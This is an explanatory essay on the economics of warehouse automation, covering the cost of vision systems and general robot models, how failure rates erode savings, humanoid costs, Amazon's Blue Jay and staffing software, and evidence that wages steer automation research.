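Before a robot can pick anything, it needs computer vision, software that recognises what its cameras see. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when computer vision costs less than having workers do the same visual tasks. They identified 420 such tasks in American jobs, such as checking products for damage, and asked people familiar with each one how accurate a machine would need to be. They then estimated the cost of building and running a system that accurate and compared it with the pay of the workers who spend time on the task.

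Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients takes about 6% of a baker's time, so a vision system could save at most about $14,000 a year. A full system costs $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. Over five years, at the 5% interest rate they use, engineering alone costs about $2.9 million, while the saving is about $64,000. The system would have to serve at least 45 such bakeries to pay for itself. They call the point where a system's average cost equals the cost of human labour its "minimum viable scale".

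They found that firms would save money by automating only 23% of vision tasks, measured by the wages paid for them. Even with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the share rose only to 49%. It would reach 88% if one system served the whole American economy. Even a firm with as many workers as Walmart could not profitably automate 15% of its vision tasks. The spread of vision software therefore depended heavily on suppliers that could sell one system to many customers.

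The study covers visual tasks, not lifting, so the 23% is not an estimate for warehouse robots. It also assumed that a system must replace the person completely. A follow-up by several of the same researchers, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), lets a firm automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* estimates that about 11% is worth automating within individual firms, and much more if many firms use the same system. The two percentages come from different models, so the drop doesn't mean that vision systems became less useful between 2024 and 2026.

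### One hundred robots or ten thousand

Training a robot's software is a fixed cost shared by the whole fleet, because a developer can copy the finished model to another robot for almost nothing. The full vision system in Svanberg and colleagues' study costs about $708,000 a year when spread over five years at 10% interest. A foundation model that can control many kinds of robot would cost much more. The figure used here for such a model, $50 million a year, is invented.

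| Robots in the fleet | Vision system, cost per robot per year | General model, cost per robot per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | $7,100 | $500,000 |
| 10,000 | $71 | $5,000 |

The general model costs as much per robot as about 170 hours of a worker's time when 10,000 robots share it, but with only 100 robots it costs more than each could save by working every hour of the year.

If each robot saved $73,000 a year before software costs, as the UPS truck unloader does on three shifts, it would take about 10 robots to cover the cost of the vision system and about 680 to cover the cost of the general model. UPS ordered 400, and a company that wants a general model for a fleet of that size would do better to buy robots from a supplier that spreads the cost across many customers.

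The supplier can also spread the training cost over arms, wheeled machines and humanoids if one model can run them all. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a Google DeepMind model that adapts to robots with very different shapes and sensors.

Amazon has the scale to develop its own AI. In 2025 it introduced DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates the routes of its mobile robots, and said it would cut their travel time by 10%. If the robots spent all their time travelling, 900,000 of them could do the work of a million. At a hypothetical price of $10,000 each, the 100,000 spare robots would be worth $1 billion. The same improvement would be worth $100,000 to a warehouse with 100 robots, though developing the software might cost as much as it did for Amazon. Amazon has already paid for its current robots, so it saves this money only as its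 volume grows and it buys fewer new ones.

People also supply much of the training data, and their wages are part of the fixed cost. Telexistence, a Tokyo company with more than 300 robots in Japanese convenience stores, trains its machines on sessions in which staff steer them remotely. Owens (2026) reports in *Amazon just put AI into human-trained store robots. Is this the future?* that reviewers threw out 91 of 183 recordings of a block-picking task because the robot had sat idle, the operator had picked the wrong colour or somebody's hand was in view. At that rate, each usable recording costs about as much as making two, plus the reviewer's time.

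Training on recordings of the real robot didn't always help. In a simulator, a new model completed the task 45% of the time, but a version trained on the recordings failed every time. The engineers blamed differences between the real robot and the simulated one, as well as noise in the recordings.

### Why a few per cent of failures can erase the saving

Google DeepMind released a newer model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, in November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable model for turning camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik moved metal brackets from bulk bins into containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

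That success rate could be excellent or useless, depending on what a failure costs. Suppose the UPS truck unloader handles 600 boxes an hour for 6,000 hours a year, and each failure takes a person one minute to fix, at $30 an hour.

| Success rate | Failures per hour | Cost of help per hour | Yearly saving per robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | $0.30 | $71,600 |
| 99% | 6 | $3 | $55,400 |
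| 96% | 24 | $12 | $1,400 |
| 90% | 60 | $30 | −$106,600 |

At 96%, the help costs almost exactly as much as the robot saves. The highest failure rate a firm can accept is:

highest failure rate = saving per item / cost of one failure

The robot saves about 2 cents a box before failures, and a minute of a worker's time costs 50 cents, so if each failure takes a minute to fix, the robot breaks even at a failure rate of about 4%. Slower tasks allow a higher failure rate. If a person takes a minute to pack an awkward item and a robot can do it for 25 cents, the robot could fail half the time before the saving disappeared, provided it didn't damage anything.

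Google DeepMind did not publish the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line, so it is hard to say how close the Mercedes-Benz robot is to paying for itself. If the robot succeeded 48 times in 50, its true success rate could plausibly be between 87% and 99%. In the truck-unloading example, a robot at the low end of that range would lose a lot of money, while one at the high end would save about $55,000 a year.

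Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said a few weeks of extra training had markedly improved the model, and that it lost little performance when moved to the real production line. If other sites get the same results, this kind of training could make site engineering much cheaper.

The new model is less reliable on other tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists success rates of 93% for closing a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging mug and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, up from 0%, 29% and 0% for the previous model. The new model also works 20% to 30% faster. But in a warehouse, most of these success rates would leave a person doing much of the work.

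Each further gain in accuracy tends to cost more than the last. Li and colleagues estimate that going from good to nearly perfect accuracy can cost many times as much as reaching good accuracy, so the cheapest choice is often to let AI do the easy part of the work and keep people for the rest. How much a company should spend on accuracy depends on the size of its fleet. In the truck-unloading example, raising success from 96% to 99% is worth $54,000 a year per robot. An operator with 100 robots could spend up to $5.4 million a year on that improvement, and one with 10,000 up to $540 million.

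### Renting a general model by the task

Svanberg and colleagues doubted that general models would replace specialised ones because they expected progress to slow as training costs rose and firms to keep much of the necessary data private. Private data may still be an obstacle for a warehouse with unusual products, but progress has sped up. By November 2026, general language models held the top two places in a robot-control ranking, ahead of every model designed for robots, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026).

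The improvement also appears on real machines. XDOF, a robotics company, had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra operate a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. It succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for its predecessor two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It could also tie a knot and unfold a T-shirt, which no earlier model had done in that test. Soft, shapeless goods like clothing are among the harder items for warehouse robots to handle.

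Precision has lagged. The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). The article also describes the model painting the Golden Gate Bridge with an arm that cost about $150.

A small warehouse can rent a general model and pay for each task instead of paying to train its own, so its software becomes a variable cost. But renting can be expensive. Playground found that on the hardest tasks in a test with real robots, the best language model fully finished about one in ten, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. A person who needed the same half hour would cost $15. In a simpler test at the data company Toloka, GPT-6 Astra chose the right object 90% of the time, compared with 30% for conventional software, but *Modern LLMs as robot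 control policies* (Toropov, 2026) puts the cost at about $5 an attempt. Unloading a box by hand costs about 5 cents.

These prices could fall quickly. Playground calculates that if progress since September continued for a year, the best model would finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks in about three minutes, for $12 each. The projection extends a three-month trend, and Playground sells evaluations of robot models. Even at $12, the computing would cost eight times as much as three minutes of a worker's time. But the calculation counts only the gain from failing less often, so cheaper computing would lower the cost further. For now, a warehouse robot that repeats one motion all day is better off with a smaller model of its own.

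Rapid progress also gives some firms a reason to wait. If the price of the truck unloader fell by 20% within a year, a firm that bought later would save about $12,300 a year in instalments. A dock that runs three shifts would give up $73,400 by waiting, which would take about six years of lower instalments to recover. A dock that would save only $1,400 a year with the robot would lose almost nothing, so better AI may at first delay purchases at warehouses where robots save little money.

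### What a humanoid costs

A humanoid could in theory avoid most site engineering, because it would use the same aisles, shelves and carts as people. Whether this makes it cheap depends on how much useful work its software enables it to do.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated G1, a humanoid from the Chinese firm Unitree. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times, then attempted each task ten times in rooms it had not seen, keeping only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

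The average combines tasks with very different success rates. Astra always managed to fit a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought to it, and every model could walk the robot to a goal without knocking a package out of place. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. A simulation leaves out worn grippers, dust and the cost of broken goods, so results in a real warehouse would probably be worse.

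The machine itself can be cheap. Unitree advertised the G1 from $16,000 when it launched in 2024, though versions with fingered hands cost more. On the same terms as the UPS robot, a $16,000 machine costs about $5,700 a year and would pay for itself by replacing about 190 hours of labour a year. The G1's arms can lift only a few kilograms, which rules out most truck unloading. If a robot this cheap still isn't worth buying, the reason is its limited abilities.

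Heavier industrial humanoids cost more. In 2023 Damion Shelton, then chief executive of Agility Robotics, told Bloomberg that the company's Digit robot cost about $10 to $12 an hour, based on its price and working life, and that this could fall to $2 or $3 plus software. The $10 to $12 estimate seems well below a warehouse wage, but it depends on heavy use. If $11 assumes 6,000 hours a year and nearly all of the cost is fixed, the robot costs about $33 an hour on a single shift. If Digit works at half a person's speed, it costs $22 for each hour of labour it replaces, even when it runs three shifts a day.

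### The short life of Blue Jay

Amazon's experience with Blue Jay suggests that AI can make a robot much quicker to develop without making it worth keeping. Amazon unveiled the system on 22 October 2025. It coordinated several arms to pick, stow and combine items at one station instead of three. Amazon was already testing it at a site in South Carolina, where it could handle about 75% of the types of items Amazon stores. The company planned to make it a core part of its same-day delivery sites.

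Amazon's engineers took just over a year to bring Blue Jay from concept to production, Greenawalt writes, compared with three years or more for earlier arms such as Robin and Sparrow. They tried dozens of prototypes in detailed simulations before building the robot, and reused data from robots already at work. On 25 February 2026, four months after announcing Blue Jay, Amazon added a note saying it no longer used the robot in its operations, but that the underlying technology would support other work.

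The note gives no reason. Blue Jay could have failed too often, cost too much to build or suited same-day sites less well than Amazon expected. Vulcan handled a similar range of items, so range alone probably doesn't explain it.

Faster development may make such failures more common but still leave the attempts worthwhile. If a design takes one year instead of three, a company can try three designs in the time one used to take, and drop the weak ones before installing them in dozens of buildings. Amazon can reuse Blue Jay's software in its next machine at little cost, but it presumably can't recover most of what it spent fitting the arms to the building in South Carolina.

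## Does the wish to save warehouse labour steer AI research?

Amazon's engineers spent just over a year on Blue Jay, time they could have spent on better demand forecasts or on reducing returns. Economists have long argued that companies decide what to invent partly by how much it would save them, so expensive labour should push research towards machines that replace workers. There is good evidence that this happens with machinery, but it is less clear that warehouse wages have much influence on AI research as a whole.

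### How scarce labour can speed up invention or slow it down

**Directed technical change** is the theory that prices and market size determine which kinds of technology people invent. The economist John Hicks gave an early version in 1932, writing that a change in the relative prices of labour and other inputs "is itself a spur to invention". The economic historian H. J. Habakkuk later used the idea to argue that 19th-century American manufacturers mechanised faster than British ones because American workers were scarce. Similarly, the economic historian Robert Allen points out that the new spinning machines of the 18th century spread quickly in Britain but slowly in France and India, where wages were lower and a machine saved less money.

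The UPS truck unloader shows why the effect could be strong. On a dock that runs 6,000 hours a year, the robot saves $73,400 a year when labour costs $30 an hour. If labour costs 10% more, the saving rises by 25%, to $91,400, because the cost of the robot stays the same. A supplier can then charge more or sell more robots, so it has more reason to pay for research.

But more expensive labour can also shrink the market for machines. If UPS passed its higher wages on to customers and lost 9% of its boxes as a result, the robot would save no more than it did at the old wage. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, asks which of these effects is larger.

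Let output Y depend on the number of workers L and the level of technology θ, which costs C(θ). It pays to improve the technology until the last improvement adds only as much output as it costs:

∂Y/∂θ = dC/dθ

If workers become scarce, L falls. This makes further improvements in technology more valuable if better technology reduces the output an extra worker adds (∂²Y/∂L∂θ < 0). Acemoglu calls such technology "strongly labor saving". If better technology increases the output an extra worker adds (∂²Y/∂L∂θ > 0), it is "strongly labor complementary", and scarce labour discourages improvements.

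Suppose a headset that tells pickers where to go adds $2 of output for each hour they work. In a company with 1,000 pickers who each work 2,000 hours a year, the headset is worth $4 million a year. If the company can find only 900 pickers, it is worth $3.6 million, so its developer has less reason to improve it. A robot that does a picker's job becomes more valuable, because the company has 100 unfilled jobs.

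Acemoglu notes that most standard models of economic growth assume technology that complements workers, as a headset does for pickers, so in those models scarce labour slows progress. In models where machines take over workers' tasks, scarce labour tends to speed progress, and these models describe most warehouse robots better. In theory, then, expensive warehouse labour encourages research on robots but may discourage research on tools for pickers.

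### What wages did to automation patents

Hémous, Olsen and colleagues tested the prediction on machinery patents in *Induced Automation Innovation* (2024). An earlier version circulated as *Automating labor* (2020), and the final version appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025.

They first decided which patents counted as automation. For each narrow category of machinery, they calculated the share of European patents that used terms such as "robot" or "numerical control", or that used words such as "automatic" in the same sentence as "warehouse" or "storage". They counted a category as automation if it ranked in the top 5%, which meant that at least 48% of its patents used such terms. They could then classify patents from anywhere in the world by category.

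The wages that matter to a machine maker are those its customers pay. For each firm i, Hémous and colleagues estimated this wage as an average across 41 countries:

customers' wage = κ₁ × w₁ + κ₂ × w₂ + … + κ₄₁ × w₄₁

Here w is the wage in each country, and κ is the country's weight in the firm's market. The weights depend mainly on where the firm had patented machinery before 1995. If one German firm sells mostly in Italy and another mostly in the United States, a rise in American wages gives the second firm more reason to develop automation. Comparing firms from the same country removes the effect of anything that happens to all of them, such as a German tax reform.

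The sample covers 3,236 firms and their patents from 1997 to 2011. The table gives the change in a firm's patents two years after its customers' costs rose by 1%.

| What rose by 1% | Type of patent | Change in patents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-skill wages | Automation | +2.2% to +5.3% |
| High-skill wages | Automation | −1.6% to −4.5% |
| Minimum wage | Automation | +1.4% to +2.6% |
| Low-skill wages | Other machinery | +0.3% to +1.7%, mostly too uncertain to distinguish from zero |

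The last row matters because the same firms developed both kinds of machine. If customers in high-wage countries had simply been buying more equipment of every kind, patents for other machinery should have risen too.

Germany's Hartz labour reforms of 2003–2005 provide a second test. They made low-skill labour cheaper, so foreign firms that sold a lot in Germany should have had less incentive to automate. A foreign firm with a tenth of its market in Germany had a 27% smaller increase in automation patents between 2005 and 2010 than one with no German market. The gap narrowed after 2010, which could mean that the effect was temporary or that the financial crisis had distorted it.

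A response of 2% to 5% is plausible, given that the truck unloader's yearly saving rises by about 2.5% for each 1% rise in wages. Other evidence suggests a smaller effect on robots. Hémous and colleagues converted Acemoglu and Restrepo's results on ageing countries into the same terms and got about 1.5% more robot innovation for each 1% rise in the relative pay of factory workers, though they warn that the conversion is rough.

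Inventions also build on earlier ones. Hémous and colleagues simulated a permanent worldwide fall of 10% in high-skill pay relative to low-skill pay, starting in 1995. Automation's share of machinery patents rose by 4.3 percentage points, more than twice the direct effect of the wage change, mainly because inventors learned from one another's work. Expensive labour in one decade could therefore affect which machines are available in the next.

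The study is good evidence that wages steer research on machines, but weaker evidence about warehouses, because it uses factory wages and its patent data end a year before Amazon bought Kiva. It does include handling machines, the type closest to warehouse equipment. Evidence from farming suggests that the effect reaches beyond factories. Hémous and colleagues cite Shmuel San's finding that innovation shifted towards crops that needed a lot of labour after the United States cut the supply of Mexican farm workers.

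The result for high-skill wages implies that a 5% rise in everyone's pay would have little net effect on automation. Higher pay for warehouse staff would encourage it, but higher pay for the engineers and technicians that robots need would make it more expensive to use. A raise for warehouse staff alone, like Amazon's in September 2026, should encourage automation more.

### Why Amazon has so much to gain

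Acemoglu told The New York Times in October 2025 that Amazon has a stronger incentive than any other company to work out how to automate, according to the article reprinted by CUNY Academic Commons as *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*. He expected other companies to copy any method that Amazon made profitable.

The reason is the size of Amazon's payroll. If 800,000 of its 1.2 million American employees work in warehouses and each costs $60,000 a year, a technique that cuts their labour by 1% would save Amazon $480 million a year. The same technique would save a company with 1,000 warehouse workers $600,000 a year, which would pay for only a few engineers.

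Amazon's robotics department has more than 3,000 engineers and other corporate staff. If each costs $300,000 a year, the department costs about $900 million a year, which Amazon could recover by cutting warehouse labour by about 2%, before counting the price of the robots. According to the leaked documents, the automation plan for 2025 to 2027 would cost less than $10 billion. The earlier payback calculation used this figure, so its estimate of a little over three years may be about right if the plan meets its labour targets.

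The documents also show that the wish to save labour affected research decisions. When executives presented the plan to Amazon's board in March 2024, the directors pressed them to do more with less. By autumn the robotics team had cut the plan's cost and raised its expected savings. In its strategy for 2025, the team said it was confident it could "flatten Amazon's hiring curve over the next 10 years".

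Research on patents suggests that large users of labour often do labour-saving research themselves. Montobbio, Staccioli and colleagues (2022), in *Robots and the origin of their labour-saving impact*, searched American patent applications from 2009 to 2018 for robots explicitly meant to save labour. Most of the firms holding such patents used robots rather than made them, and logistics was one of the activities they aimed to automate. A similar study by Vivarelli and colleagues, which also covers AI, lists Boeing and Amazon among the leaders.

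Patents show what a company has considered more reliably than what it will build. Amazon files hundreds a year, according to *Capitalism's Wet Dream* (2021), an article by Alessandro Delfanti of the University of Toronto, published by Socialist Project. Delfanti's analysis suggests that warehouse workers are not about to disappear, because many of the patents describe machines that monitor people or set their pace. Delfanti warns, however, that nobody can know which patents Amazon will develop and which it will use only in court. One describes a cage that would let a worker enter an area full of moving robots. Fox News reported that Amazon called such filings "forward-looking patents" and said it did not use the device in any fulfilment centre.

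Smaller developers can also justify this research if they sell to several large customers. Pickle has an order from UPS and Agility has a contract with GXO, both logistics companies, and Boston Dynamics sells its Stretch robot mainly to unload boxes. Warehouses make good first customers because they have flat floors and enough repetitive work to keep a robot busy. Dropping a parcel also does much less harm than dropping a hospital patient. Expensive warehouse labour therefore probably determines which robots many start-ups build first.

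### Saving labour without robots

Some of Amazon's research aims to save labour by deciding where people should work. In June 2026 Business Insider reported on software called Full Facility Load Balancing, which rechecks staffing about every three minutes and suggests which workers to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones. Internal documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). Amazon called the figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

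Suppose a warehouse needs 20 people packing and 10 sorting in the first hour, then 10 packing and 20 sorting in the second. If each task has a fixed team large enough for its busiest hour, the warehouse needs 40 people. If ten people move from packing to sorting after the first hour, it needs 30, a quarter fewer. The real saving would be much smaller, because managers already move people around.

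The projected 7 million hours equal about 3,500 full-time jobs, or 0.3% of Amazon's American workforce. Replacing that many hours with truck-unloading robots would take about 1,170 robots working three shifts, at a cost of $350 million at the UPS price. Software needs no arms or conveyors, and Amazon can copy it to another building cheaply. The incentive to save labour may therefore lead to more research on scheduling than the attention paid to robots suggests.

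Moving workers also takes time. If a worker needs ten minutes to walk to another area and sign in, the move saves labour only if the slowdown lasts longer than that. Some managers told Amazon that the software overreacted to brief slowdowns and missed what was happening on the floor, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026). They ignored its suggestions or asked engineers to switch it off. Amazon's documents also described sites that kept too many people in one area or hid hours by altering time records, IT之家 reports.

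Amazon's planners concluded that advice alone would not change managers' behaviour, and made "hard enforcement" their goal for 2026. The company told Business Insider that it was testing the software at only a few American sites, that managers still made the final decisions and that the problems were not widespread. The projected saving, if it is achievable, depends on whether the software's estimates of how many workers are needed are more accurate than the managers'. A manager who keeps two spare people may be wasting their time or preparing for a rush that the software can't foresee.

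An earlier generation of software saved managers' labour. In 2012 a logistics warehouse manager supervised about ten workers, according to BloombergQuint, while automation later let each supervisor at an Amazon fulfilment centre manage dozens. A building with 1,000 workers would need 100 supervisors if each managed ten people and about 33 if each managed 30.

### Is there too much research on replacing workers?

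A company may profit from replacing a worker even when society loses. Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour, and the worker's next-best job would be worth $22 an hour to the worker and the government together. A robot that costs $27 an hour saves the company $3, but the worker and the government lose $8, so the overall loss is $5. If the robot costs $15 an hour, the company saves $15 and the worker and the government still lose $8, so the overall gain is $7.

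In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that companies put too much research into automation and too little into creating new tasks for people, partly because taxes favour machines. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson argues that AI that imitates people can weaken workers' bargaining power, whereas AI that lets people do new things keeps them valuable to employers.

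The example also shows why it is hard to judge research by its first results. Cutting the robot's cost from $31 an hour to $27 does harm, because the company now buys a robot that is barely cheaper than a person. But the research may prove worthwhile if it later makes a $15 robot possible. Because inventions build on one another, stopping the first improvement could prevent the second.

*AI and Shared Prosperity* (Klinova and Korinek, 2021) proposes that developers estimate an AI system's effect on the demand for labour before they build it. A developer would ask which workers the system displaces and which it requires, whether lower prices will raise sales, and how suppliers and competitors will respond. The paper doesn't treat automation as always harmful, since automation has raised living standards and made some jobs safer.

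In one of their examples, driverless grocery vans would replace delivery workers, but cheaper delivery would lead more households to order online. Grocers would then need more people to pick orders, a job that customers in shops do unpaid. A technology that replaces one group of workers could therefore increase demand for another, although automated warehouses like Ocado's would weaken that effect.

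Klinova and Korinek also argue that AI is not always good for workers, even when it helps them instead of replacing them. If AI lets each person produce 10% more an hour and the company's sales don't grow, the company needs about 9% fewer people. Amazon's staffing software, for example, doesn't replace any particular worker or immediately eliminate any job, but its purpose is to get the same work done in fewer hours.

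The name of a technology is an even poorer guide. The word "cobot" dates from the 1990s and describes robots that work with people. A writer in Tech Policy Press argues that many such systems leave people serving the machine, for instance by clearing its jams. In leaked documents, Amazon considered using "cobot" in place of "robot", though the company says it does not insist that executives avoid particular words.

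### The case for the research

Defenders of automation say it lowers prices. If Amazon saved 30 cents an item and passed it all on, a household that bought 100 items a year would save $30. This small gain would reach tens of millions of households, while the losses would fall on far fewer people. Amazon would pass on less if it had little competition.

A second defence is that robots spare people dangerous work. The study of 141 Amazon warehouses found that robots reduced severe injuries but increased minor ones. Research aimed at saving labour may therefore make warehouses safer in some ways, but companies would probably choose different projects if safety were the main goal. For example, they might develop a machine that lifts heavy boxes without raising the number each worker has to handle.

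Labour shortages are a stronger argument where they exist, because a robot that fills a vacancy displaces nobody. In 2022 Fortune reported on a leaked Amazon memo warning that the company could run out of people to hire for its American warehouses by 2024. The memo's method had predicted with 94% accuracy which areas would be short of staff before the Prime Day sale in June 2021, and those areas had delivery delays. An Amazon spokesperson said that the company writes many draft documents to test assumptions and doesn't use all of them to make decisions.

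Amazon evidently did not run out of workers, since it announced more than 300,000 holiday jobs in 2026. It could also have attracted more people by raising pay, as the company in Emanuel and Harrington's study did. In some of the areas where it expected shortages, Amazon was also trying to sublet warehouse space. A shortage at the current wage is therefore a weaker reason for robots than a shortage that persists after pay rises.

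These replies make a general limit on warehouse automation hard to justify, but they don't remove the reasons companies might automate too much. Lower taxes on labour would weaken one of those reasons without requiring officials to predict which inventions will help workers.

### Do warehouses steer AI, or does AI steer warehouses?

Market size suggests that warehouses have little influence on general AI. They employ slightly more than 1% of American workers. At a loaded wage of $32 an hour, the industry's labour costs about $115 billion a year. No invention could save warehouses more than that on labour for their current work, and a realistic one would save far less. A developer can also sell a general model to offices, hospitals and software companies, so it has little reason to design the model around picking and packing.

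In February 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors to expect about $100 billion of capital spending that year, most of it on AI for the company's cloud business. The warehouse automation plan, at less than $10 billion over three years, comes to at most $3.3 billion a year, or about 3% as much. Neither figure measures research alone, since the first is mostly for data centres and the second is probably mostly for robots. But Amazon has more reason than any other company to automate warehouses, and even it invests far less in doing so than in general AI.

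The patent evidence gives a rough estimate of how much warehouse wages affect automation research. Suppose warehouses make up 5% of the market for automated machinery. If warehouse wages rose by 10% after inflation and other wages stayed the same, the average wage paid by machine makers' customers would rise by 0.5%. At the rates Hémous and colleagues found, automation patents would then rise by about 1% to 2.5%. Makers of conveyors and warehouse robots would respond much more strongly, since warehouses are their main market. Research on language models might hardly respond.

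The study also does not show that wages steer AI research in general, because it covers only machinery. Hémous and colleagues call for research on whether rising pay for highly skilled workers encourages the development of AI that does their work, according to *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, a University of Zurich press release on AlphaGalileo. If it does, the salaries of programmers and lawyers probably matter far more to AI developers than the pay of warehouse pickers.

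Examples of AI research influencing warehouse automation are easier to find than examples of the reverse. General language models, which their developers did not design for robots, already lead a robot-control ranking, and Pickle adapts pretrained models for its truck unloader. Exotec, which makes warehouse robots, describes Amazon's Project Eluna as an AI assistant that finds the causes of hold-ups in a warehouse and suggests fixes to staff. Eluna also seems to apply techniques that spread first in other industries.

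Warehouses probably have more influence on the part of AI that deals with physical objects. A general model can learn from text and video on the internet, but much less data exists on how hard to grip a box or what happens when a suction cup slips. Amazon's Robin arms have sorted billions of packages, and few other robots are likely to have produced as many examples of real handling. If developers train on records like these, their robots will improve fastest at the tasks warehouses pay for, and may improve more slowly at cooking or caring for people, where companies have collected much less data.
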